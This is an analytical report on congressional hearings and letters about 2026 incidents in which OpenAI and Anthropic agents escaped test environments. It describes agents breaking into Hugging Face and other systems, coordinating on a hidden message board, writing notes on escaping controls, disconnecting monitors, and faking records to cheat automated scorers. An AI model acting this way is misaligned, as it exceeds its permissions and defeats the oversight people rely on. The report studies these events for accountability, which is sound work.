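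A private meeting gives the company the most control. In late July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Warner's spokesperson confirmed the plan but would not disclose the agenda. Warner might well learn more privately than in five minutes of questioning at a hearing. But other legislators would have no record to check or build on, and a false answer might not be a crime, because the meeting was not part of a committee's investigation.

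### How a public hearing works

Witnesses normally submit a written statement in advance and summarise it aloud in five minutes. The written version is often much more informative, but a company can prepare it as carefully as a press release. *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025), for example, contains an editor's note, left in by accident, that begins "could we say something like". Under House rules, private witnesses must also disclose related government contracts and payments from foreign governments.

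The chair then usually swears in the witnesses, as happened at the hearings of December 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. In the House, each member generally has five minutes to question the witnesses, and the parties alternate. Answers count toward the five minutes, so a long answer can prevent a second question. At the December hearing, one member had 20 seconds left for two witnesses.

Under their rules, House committees can avoid this problem by setting aside up to an hour, split equally between the parties, for selected members or committee staff to question a witness at greater length. The December hearing did not use this procedure.

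The rules of both chambers entitle the minority party to call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings on a subject if most of its members on the committee ask. In practice, the chair usually lets the ranking member choose a witness for the main panel.

After the hearing, members can send witnesses questions for the record, which the witnesses answer in writing. These are the best way to get dates, numbers and other facts that a witness can't be expected to remember. But lawyers can draft the answers, and the member can't immediately ask a follow-up.

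### December 2025: Anthropic sends an expert

On 26 November 2025, two weeks after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign, three House Republicans asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify on 17 December. They were Andrew Garbarino, chair of the homeland security committee, and the subcommittee chairs Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen. Their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) gave Amodei a week to confirm. They sent copies to the senior Democrats.

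The letter was friendly. It credited Anthropic with a "central role" in detecting and disrupting the attack, and it did not list questions or demand documents. The invitation was to a broad hearing that would cover quantum computing and cloud services as well as AI.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which studies how its models could be misused. Google sent Royal Hansen, its vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering. The other witnesses were Eddy Zervigon, who runs the encryption company Quantum XChange, and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who once led security at Twitter. Nobody mentioned Amodei's absence, according to Rev's transcript, *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

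Graham's written statement, which the committee published with Hansen's, added several facts to those in the committee's summary of Anthropic's original report:

- Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.
- It estimated that one human operator had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team.
- It linked the attackers to China partly through their choice of targets and the network they used to hide their location.
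- The operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays.

The details about working hours help outsiders judge the attribution a little better, but they don't prove it, since a careful impostor could keep the same hours. Anthropic did not release the technical evidence that would let others check the attribution. Graham acknowledged that the ten-person figure was a preliminary estimate.

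The questioning added much less, with about 70 minutes divided among four witnesses and three broad subjects. The best question came from Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, who asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack, what it had learned and how it would detect the next one faster. Graham explained how the attackers had got around Anthropic's safeguards, partly by hiding their location. He did not get to the second and third parts before Magaziner moved on, although his written statement described improved detection tools.

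Members also didn't ask how many of the targeted companies were American, or what the attackers had stolen from the few targets they breached. Magaziner described the campaign as an attack on American organisations, and Ogles called it an attempt to undermine the United States. But Graham said in a written statement that the targets were foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may have been American.

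Some questions covered subjects the witnesses did not know well. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat from Michigan, asked what share of their staff were immigrants, and Hansen offered to consult Google's human resources department. Graham could not answer when Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for its help, or when Dale Strong, a Republican from Alabama, asked what the department could see of such attacks. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican from Texas, asked whether the attackers were still hiding inside Claude, and Graham explained that they had misused the product without breaking into Anthropic.

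The witnesses were better prepared to say what they wanted from Congress, and most of it would have suited their employers.

| Witness | Main requests | The employer's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Graham, Anthropic | A firm legal basis for government testing of models, disclosure standards for large developers, more sharing of threat information and strict controls on chip exports to China | Anthropic already submits models for testing voluntarily, and export controls hold back Chinese rivals |
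| Hansen, Google | Industry security standards, newer software and renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats | Google sells cloud services that replace old systems |
| Zervigon, Quantum XChange | Money and earlier deadlines for encryption that can withstand quantum computers | The company sells this kind of encryption |
| Coates, Seven Hill Ventures | Renewal of the 2015 law, clear rules and disclosure of which AI models a software product contains | The firm invests in cybersecurity companies |

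These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they may explain why no witness at the hearing proposed a legal duty for developers to report attacks like this one. When Magaziner asked what regulation was necessary, Hansen described a voluntary framework that Google had published.

The committee seemed content with this cooperative approach. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025) highlighted Hansen's advice to modernise old software. Ogles ended the hearing by thanking the witnesses and promising to answer their calls.

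### June 2026: an industry body speaks for six companies

Ogles's cybersecurity subcommittee held another hearing on the subject on 4 June 2026. Google sent Sandra Joyce, who leads its threat intelligence group, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sent a witness. The nearest substitute was Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

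Meserole could describe the whole industry. In his written statement, which the committee published with Joyce's in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), he argued that the models' hacking ability should not have surprised anyone. Researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best models would score 87 per cent on a well-known programming test a year later. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93 per cent.

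He also said he would not advocate specific policies, because the forum has a rule against lobbying. Yet in his statement he made a policy recommendation, advising policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. This would spare the forum's members a new reporting system.

The greater problem is that an industry body cannot account for what happened inside a member company. By the time of the hearing, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed its agents' message board and some forbidden internet access. Meserole had no evident reason to know about either. An OpenAI engineer might have known, but would probably have mentioned it only if asked a precise question about test environments.

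The other two witnesses had more freedom to criticise. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, said that software makers had fixed only 6 per cent of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed using Mythos. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the government could use AI for mass surveillance. He was probably the Democrats' choice, since Delia Ramirez, the ranking member, put all her first-round questions to him.

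Ramirez asked Guariglia who would be legally responsible if an autonomous system protecting a city's water supply made a bad decision. Guariglia said he did not know, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). The subcommittee had not invited a liability lawyer, who would have been a good person to ask.

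Ogles said the committee had also held roundtables and briefings with leading AI developers. Those meetings may have been more revealing than the hearing, but the public could not judge them. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) presented the June hearing largely as a discussion of how America could stay ahead.

### September 2026: a hearing about OpenAI without OpenAI

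Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee took a more confrontational approach on 30 September, at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined. An OpenAI spokesperson said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

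OpenAI's complaint about getting five days' notice is reasonable, since that is short for a chief executive and Amodei had received three weeks, but it does not explain why no one else from the company testified. The timing was also awkward for Hawley's own inquiry, because the hearing came a day before OpenAI's answers to his written questions were due. Reuters reported that he had set a deadline of 1 October.

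Altman may also have had legal reasons to be cautious, since anything he said under oath could have become evidence in a lawsuit filed the day before the hearing. An advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California over the break-in, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the lawsuit meritless.

Five outsiders testified instead. Chris Painter, METR's president, knew the most about the incident. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. He said that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs, and that the Hugging Face break-in was an offshoot of a more ambitious effort.

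METR had read OpenAI's records, so Painter could describe the agents' behaviour in unusual detail. Liu reports that Painter said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, fewer than the tens of thousands in METR's own report. Painter also warned that agents now work too fast for people to supervise closely, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

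Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. He recommended independent tests throughout a model's development, and wanted companies to preserve the reasoning models write down as they work. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not understand. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that was partly unintelligible, and had no reliable way to monitor it. This could become a serious problem for congressional investigators, because an agent's subpoenaed logs are much less useful if nobody can read them.

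Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, spoke mostly about the future. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a roughly 50 per cent chance that AI companies would fully automate their own research by the end of 2028. He said people would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, depending on those systems to explain what was happening. This was a personal forecast, but it gave senators a reason to care about a break-in that had done limited damage.

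Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described a different danger. An attacker had used AI to find the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and to try thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette's testimony was a reminder that ordinary precautions still work, although many small American utilities lack the staff to take them. It had little bearing on how developers should contain their own models.

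### The argument over liability and China

Hawley focused mainly on who should pay when AI agents cause harm. He argued that their makers should compensate the people harmed, as with any other product. The day before, he had announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to companies and users who deploy agents to commit crimes.

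Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought victims could already use state laws on negligence and defective products. Federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices might also apply. Criminal law was less suitable, because prosecutors often have to prove that a person intended the crime. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

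This goes further than Hawley's bill, although his slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds like strict liability. To prove recklessness in a case like the Hugging Face attack, a victim would need to show what OpenAI's staff knew about the earlier warnings and why they continued testing. Under strict liability, the victim would mostly need to prove that the agents caused the damage.

Several senators worried that regulation would help China. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Rick Scott, a Republican from Florida, made a similar case for staying competitive. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, also feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage. But Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

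The panel included no specialist on Chinese AI policy, so the hearing could hardly settle the competition argument. That argument is also stronger against a pause than against liability. A developer liable for its models' break-ins could keep training them, but would have more reason to isolate its tests.

The White House preferred voluntary commitments. The day before the hearing, AI executives had met privately with President Trump and Speaker Johnson and signed a set of safety principles that Trump called "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, pointed out that companies could stop feeling bound. He and Hawley supported a separate bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Andy Kim, the ranking member, also said voluntary promises were not enough, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

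### The chief executive or the engineer?

The main reason to call the chief executive is his authority. Altman could say whether OpenAI would publish its logs, support Hawley's bill or compensate a victim, and others at the company would have to act on his answer. Answering publicly under oath also makes it harder for him to claim later that a subordinate misunderstood. Greg Casar and his colleagues wanted this kind of accountability when they asked for chief executives to testify under oath.

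A chief executive's public position can change. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI in Senate testimony during the Biden administration. When he testified there again during Trump's second term, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, suspected that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the political mood. A promise at a hearing is therefore most useful if it is specific and has a date, so the committee can check whether the company kept it.

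Engineers who ran the tests and received the alarms are the best source on systemic failures. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), published the day before the September hearing, argued that the government should examine such failures as a basis for regulation. These engineers can also correct a mistaken question on the spot, as Graham did when Luttrell thought that hackers had got inside Claude.

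The December hearing supports this view, with some reservations. The committee lost little by accepting Graham as a substitute for Amodei, because it wanted little that only a chief executive could give. Graham knew how the attack had worked, and Amodei probably would not have added much on that subject. Amodei could have spoken with more authority about whether Anthropic would accept a duty to report attacks, but nobody asked about that.

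In September, the senators lacked both kinds of witness. Painter could tell them what the agents had done, but neither he nor the other panellists could answer for OpenAI's decisions.

| Question for OpenAI | Best witness |
|---|---|
| Why did staff advise on 27 June that the test could continue? | The staff who gave the advice |
| What did managers know when hacking tests resumed on 7 July? | The managers who approved them |
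| Why did the first announcement omit the earlier warnings? | Whoever approved the announcement, and Altman if he did |
| Will OpenAI publish the logs? | Altman |
| Would OpenAI accept strict liability? | Altman |

The most important questions about the incident itself are for staff and managers. If Altman had appeared alone, he could truthfully have said that he did not handle the 27 June alarm and would have to check. The hearing would have been memorable, and he might have made a promise, but senators probably would not have got an explanation of the incident.

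A committee would do better to question the engineers in transcribed interviews before calling Altman. It could then ask him about particular decisions and notice if his account differed from theirs. If it had time for only one hearing, it could seat an engineer beside him so that neither could avoid a question by saying the other knew the answer.

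## What the letters of 2026 asked and what the companies answered

In August and September 2026, members of both parties also sent OpenAI and Anthropic long lists of written questions about the break-ins. Both companies gave fairly detailed accounts of the incidents they had already disclosed. They said much less about how often their models had escaped before, and neither published its logs.

### The questions of 10 August

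A group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. According to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. OpenAI received 23 numbered questions and Anthropic 17, many of them in several parts. The members asked each company to publish its logs and answer by 24 August.

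Roughly half of the questions to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face attack, such as when the agents reached the internet and what they took. The rest concerned the company's wider record. In the letter, released by Rep. Casar's office, the members asked how often in the past year a model inside OpenAI had exceeded its permissions, and how many of those cases the company had reported to anyone. They also cited two Reuters reports, one on earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected and one on notes an agent had left on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

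The members wrote that in February 2026, months before the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy, meaning a model's ability to work alone for long periods. The same month, it released a model that it rated as high-risk for hacking. It omitted certain safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework prescribed, reasoning that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The members asked how OpenAI would follow its framework now that its agents had clearly shown this ability.

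The letter to Anthropic, also from the Office of Rep. Casar, asked whether the company had checked the test environment of its contractor, Irregular, and why Irregular had noticed nothing. It also questioned the evidence for Anthropic's July explanation that its models had believed everything was simulated. That explanation seemed to rest on what the models had written while reasoning, and the members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such writing often leaves out what drives a model's behavior. They asked whether the company had tested the explanation in any other way, for example by rerunning the tasks under changed conditions.

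Both lists included factual questions and demands for promises. The members asked each company to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, a guarantee no careful engineer could give.

### The two replies

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline. OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August, according to Casar's letter. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives the date as 2 September, when Casar's office made the reply public.

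OpenAI's reply referred the members to material already published: a talk its staff gave on 6 August at the Black Hat security conference, its own account of 26 August, the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. It also mentioned work on shutting down dangerous runs automatically, which OpenAI had announced in its August account.

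Those documents contained much of what the members wanted to know about the attack. OpenAI wrote that an agent left the first note on the message board on 12 May, an agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and agents gained administrator-level control of Artifactory on 26 June. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had full control of a research cluster. OpenAI wrote that "this incident should never have occurred" and accepted some blame for how it had trained the main model. During one training run, agents had increasingly looked for hidden files and scoring code, and the training had rewarded them for it.

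The members asked whether OpenAI had monitored the agents, and whether models under evaluation ran by default on a separate system without monitoring. OpenAI's account largely answered both questions. The company used AI systems to read the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal programming work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The members had also asked about the earlier tests with disconnected monitors, but OpenAI did not describe, confirm or deny those tests in any document, as Casar later complained.

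Anthropic's reply contained one candid passage, about the malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 had published. Casar's answer, released by his office, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model had "correctly identified that publishing the package would be a real-world attack" if its surroundings were real. The model then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic also described follow-up experiments to test the models' beliefs, but gave few results. It said that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar fairly objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. OpenAI had similarly claimed in August that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used in ChatGPT, and outsiders could not check that either.

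Casar's 2 September letters list what he thought the replies had left out. Because he is a critic, the table sets his points beside what the companies published.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Will you publish the logs? | No; it pointed to METR's inquiry, which quotes short extracts | No |
| How many earlier escapes were there? | A footnote mentioned activity in May and June but gave no number | No number in the reply; it disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September |
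| How did you classify the models' risk? | Left out | The members did not ask |
| Whom in government did you tell? | Named nobody | Left out |
| What were the task prompts and scoring rules? | Pointed to reports that describe them but do not reproduce them | Did not fully answer |
| What became of the stolen credentials and data? | Did not say what it had kept or where the rest went | Casar did not list this as a gap |
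| Had anything disconnected the monitors in earlier tests? | Left out | Casar did not list this as a gap |
| Do you guarantee that this will not happen again? | Left out | Left out |

The missing count of earlier escapes is easier to excuse than the other gaps, because OpenAI was still searching its records in August and may not have had a reliable number. But it could have given the number it knew of and said that the search was continuing. It should have known how it had classified its models, because its framework requires it to classify them. It should also have been able to say easily whether it had told the government. OpenAI may have had legal reasons for saying nothing, but it does not seem to have given Casar any.

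Publishing the logs would have been harder, because the message board alone held about 1.2 million relevant entries and the agents' transcripts probably included working methods of attack. Those methods are a good reason to remove some passages before publication, but they do not explain why OpenAI offered the members no edited set of logs.

### After Casar's second letters

Casar alone signed the 2 September letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave the companies until 15 September to reply. In the OpenAI letter, he called the researchers from METR and Redwood "hand-picked investigators" and wrote that six days of supervised access was not public release. He asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic had by then agreed to a METR review, so he also asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's,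 with METR's full findings and a publication date.

Neither company appears to have published a reply, but Anthropic publicly answered two of the members' questions on 9 September, six days before the deadline. Casar had asked whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones, and the company announced a fourth. It also withdrew much of its claim about what the models had believed, on nearly the same grounds the members had raised in August. Anthropic does not seem to have answered Casar's questions about network traffic or about how often models used inside the company had exceeded their permissions.

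ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Casar would sponsor the House version of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. The bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar's letters had asked whether the companies would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself before they had better safeguards, and neither company answered that question in its reply.

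Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, also House Democrats, then sent a broader request to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, with a deadline of 2 October. Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti* reports that they asked for a complete list of attempts by the companies' models to access outside systems, and details of the safeguards meant to prevent more. The lawmakers cited an OpenAI agent that had reached confidential data on an Australian government health portal in June.

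Asking all five companies the same question was better than sending each a separate list, because their answers could have shown Congress whether OpenAI and Anthropic had an unusual problem or were only unusual in reporting it. But the request was only a member letter, and none of the companies seems to have published an answer.

### The senators' letters of September

Three senators pressed OpenAI in the second week of September. Only Josh Hawley's letter was a committee request, because he wrote as the chair of a panel.

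| Senator | What the letter asked for | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri | Answers to 16 questions, and internal documents | 1 October | A general statement from OpenAI and a hearing without it |
| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut | Answers to seven questions, mainly about undisclosed activity and limits on METR | 24 September | No published reply |
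| Chris Van Hollen, Democrat of Maryland | Immediate access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information about OpenAI's models | None reported | The same general statement |

Hawley's six-page letter asked for the most, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) describes it. He wanted a timeline with the time of each event, the identity of every model involved, and an explanation of why OpenAI kept testing after the early warnings. He also asked about the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The documents he requested included source code, logs, internal communications, incident records and the agreements with outside auditors.

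Casar had asked OpenAI to explain itself and publish the logs, which would mostly show what the agents did. The internal communications would show how people at the company interpreted the warnings and who decided to continue. Hawley had already reached some conclusions. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he called OpenAI's failure to take more drastic action "reckless" and opened the inquiry in response to OpenAI's own findings.

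OpenAI did not answer the accusation directly. Its spokesperson told reporters that the attack was a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI, and added, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) carried the same statement. OpenAI had responded to Casar the same way, but the report was a weaker answer to Hawley. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but did not include the messages that would show why they had not.

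OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to Hawley's questions, though it may have replied privately. No committee is publicly known to have subpoenaed the company over the attack. The inquiry's visible results are the hearing of 30 September and Hawley's outline of a liability bill. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, the bill would let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. OpenAI's internal messages would be the obvious place to look for evidence of such knowledge.

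*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2026) says that reporting by The New York Times prompted Blumenthal's letter. Outside researchers had also found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every website the agents had used this way. He also asked when OpenAI had found out, because the researchers suggested that it knew by June and had tried to cut off the agents' access.

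Casar had put nearly the same question to OpenAI on 10 August, asking whether it had identified every unauthorised action its models took. OpenAI did not answer this on 31 August. Less than two weeks later, a senator cited 20,000 posts that outsiders had found on the open web. If the researchers were right that OpenAI knew by June, it left out something it could have told Casar.

Blumenthal also asked what OpenAI had done to find out whether technical changes in GPT-6 Astra would affect the company's records of what agents do and how they reason. OpenAI had released the model on 3 September and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier ones.

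Van Hollen instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to its information. Those agencies have more technical staff than a Senate office and might learn more from the material, but they would not have to publish their findings, so the public might learn less.

### What METR and Redwood could find out

OpenAI answered demands for the logs by saying that independent researchers had read them. METR and Redwood Research did a serious inquiry, and Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal all relied on it. But its terms left out most of what the legislators wanted to know about OpenAI's own conduct.

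METR and Redwood agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. METR lists seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated other systems, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how OpenAI had investigated and responded. The two groups therefore had no mandate to examine the decisions to continue testing, and Hawley could not have based his main accusation on their findings.

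The researchers were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and added a larger set, selected by a simple search for agents' use of the message board. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They took no payment from OpenAI and talked at some length with nine of its researchers.

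Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data came from its last seven days. The researchers also requested and received the transcript of an agent that had taken control of Artifactory on 26 June. Blumenthal was right about the practical effect, since the inquiry did not cover the first escapes in May or the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

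Hawley complained that the auditors could not query the main model. METR confirms this and adds that OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had cut off access to it after the attack. Hawley also wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the model. METR's report marks one such redaction, about how OpenAI had trained and used the model, which the company wanted to keep secret for commercial reasons. METR was otherwise satisfied with the redactions, so "many" looks like an exaggeration if Hawley meant METR's report, though Axios understood him to mean OpenAI's own report.

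Though limited, the inquiry gave Congress findings it could not easily have got elsewhere. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not built either model to be unusually obedient or dangerous, although it had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards for the test. METR also estimated that agents could not solve roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the test tasks in the intended way. This made cheating attractive, which suggests that checking for such tasks would be a simple precaution in future tests.

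The findings on concealment were less alarming than some of the letters implied. Casar wrote that agents had faked records to avoid detection, and Blumenthal wrote that they had worried about being caught. Both statements are true, but the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. METR and Redwood reported in a shorter summary that deceiving people only rarely seemed to be the agents' goal. An agent that cheats on its score and hides the evidence is still hard to supervise, but the difference between fooling a scorer and deceiving people is relevant to a senator deciding what to require of developers.

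The inquiry also showed the difficulties Congress would face if it got the logs. In at least 96 transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples METR found were small and obvious, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts lacked short stretches of activity, and none gave the time of each action. The researchers had far too much to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied free.

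Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR noticed no case in which they lied, but was not confident it would have noticed one. A committee that subpoenaed the full logs would need its own technical staff, preferably assisted by a model from another company.

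### Which disclosures the letters can explain

Dates can rule out some claims about what the letters achieved, since a letter cannot have caused a disclosure made before Congress sent it. Dates are less useful for later disclosures, because the companies were also under pressure from journalists, customers and investigators.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | Earlier published request from Congress | Other likely trigger |
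|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models attacked Hugging Face | None | Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July |
| 24–29 July | OpenAI promises a technical report and an outside review | None | Pressure from the industry |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports access to accounts on four other services | None | Its own review |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents | None | OpenAI's announcement, which prompted a search |
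| 4 August | OpenAI reports an escape from Irregular's test | Briefing request of 31 July, about Hugging Face | Irregular's warning of 29 July |
| 5 August | Meta confirms a break-in | None to Meta | A news report |
| 6 August | OpenAI describes agents' activity in May | Briefing request of 31 July | A scheduled security conference |
| 24 August | Anthropic replies to the House members | Their letter of 10 August | None needed |
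| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account | The letter of 10 August | Its promise in July |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to the House members | The letter of 10 August | None needed |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth incident and corrects its July explanation | Casar's letters of 10 August and 2 September | Its own wider search |
| Late September | OpenAI reports that agents interacted with US government websites | Letters from Casar, Blumenthal and Hawley | Its own review, press reports and state investigators |

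The companies published nearly all the basic facts before Congress asked for them. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. By 29 July OpenAI had said the report would appear within weeks and that METR and Redwood would review the models' behaviour.

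The first published congressional request to OpenAI about the attack is a letter dated 31 July, in which Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez asked for a briefing. They drew on OpenAI's disclosures of 21 and 28 July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's copy of the letter. Legislators may have asked privately before then, perhaps at Sam Altman's planned meeting with Mark Warner.

It is harder to tell how much the letter of 10 August influenced OpenAI's report of 26 August, which appeared two days after the members' deadline. The letter may have made OpenAI finish sooner or include more. But the report had been coming since July, and it left out the risk classifications and the disconnected monitors, both of which the members had asked about. OpenAI would probably have addressed both if it had written the report mainly to satisfy the members.

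The two replies are the only disclosures that clearly would not have existed without the letters. OpenAI's reply seems to have added very little to what the company had already published, apart from a footnote confirming other activity in May and June. Anthropic said more about how its models had reasoned and how it was testing its explanation.

If the letters had a wider effect, it was most likely Anthropic's correction of 9 September. The members had questioned the company's reasoning in August, and a month later it conceded much of their point. Casar's second letter, sent a week before the correction, had also asked whether there were more incidents, but Anthropic could hardly have searched 481 million transcripts in that week just because of it. The company was already running experiments when it first replied, and the members had taken their objection from Anthropic's own research, which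 its staff knew well. The letters may have made it more awkward to leave the July explanation uncorrected, but the company had its own reasons to check it.

OpenAI's disclosure in late September has more possible causes than any other. It said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the disclosure followed the company's own review, and that OpenAI had notified affected organisations. Blumenthal had asked for this sort of information by 24 September, at about the same time. But journalists had been finding other such sites for weeks, and California's attorney general had announced an investigation that month. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports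 that 15 other state attorneys general were also seeking information. OpenAI would also have found it hard to keep the incidents quiet once it had told the two federal agencies about them.

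## What earlier hearings on corporate breaches changed

The 2026 letters produced little information that OpenAI and Anthropic would not have published anyway, but those inquiries are only months old. Older hearings on hacked companies are more informative because enough time has passed to see what the companies and Congress did next.

People who say that a hearing "worked" may mean any of three things:

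- **The hearing brought out a fact.** Someone said or wrote something for the hearing that nobody had published before.
- **The company changed a practice.** It began to do something differently, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. A promise to do so is not yet a change.
- **Congress passed a law.** A bill introduced in the week of the hearing does not count unless it was later enacted.

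It is fairly easy to check whether a fact was new. The other two effects are harder to establish, because a large breach also brings lawsuits, angry customers and regulators, any of which could explain what happened next. The order of events helps, but a company may make changes before a hearing so that its witness has good news to report.

### Equifax, 2017

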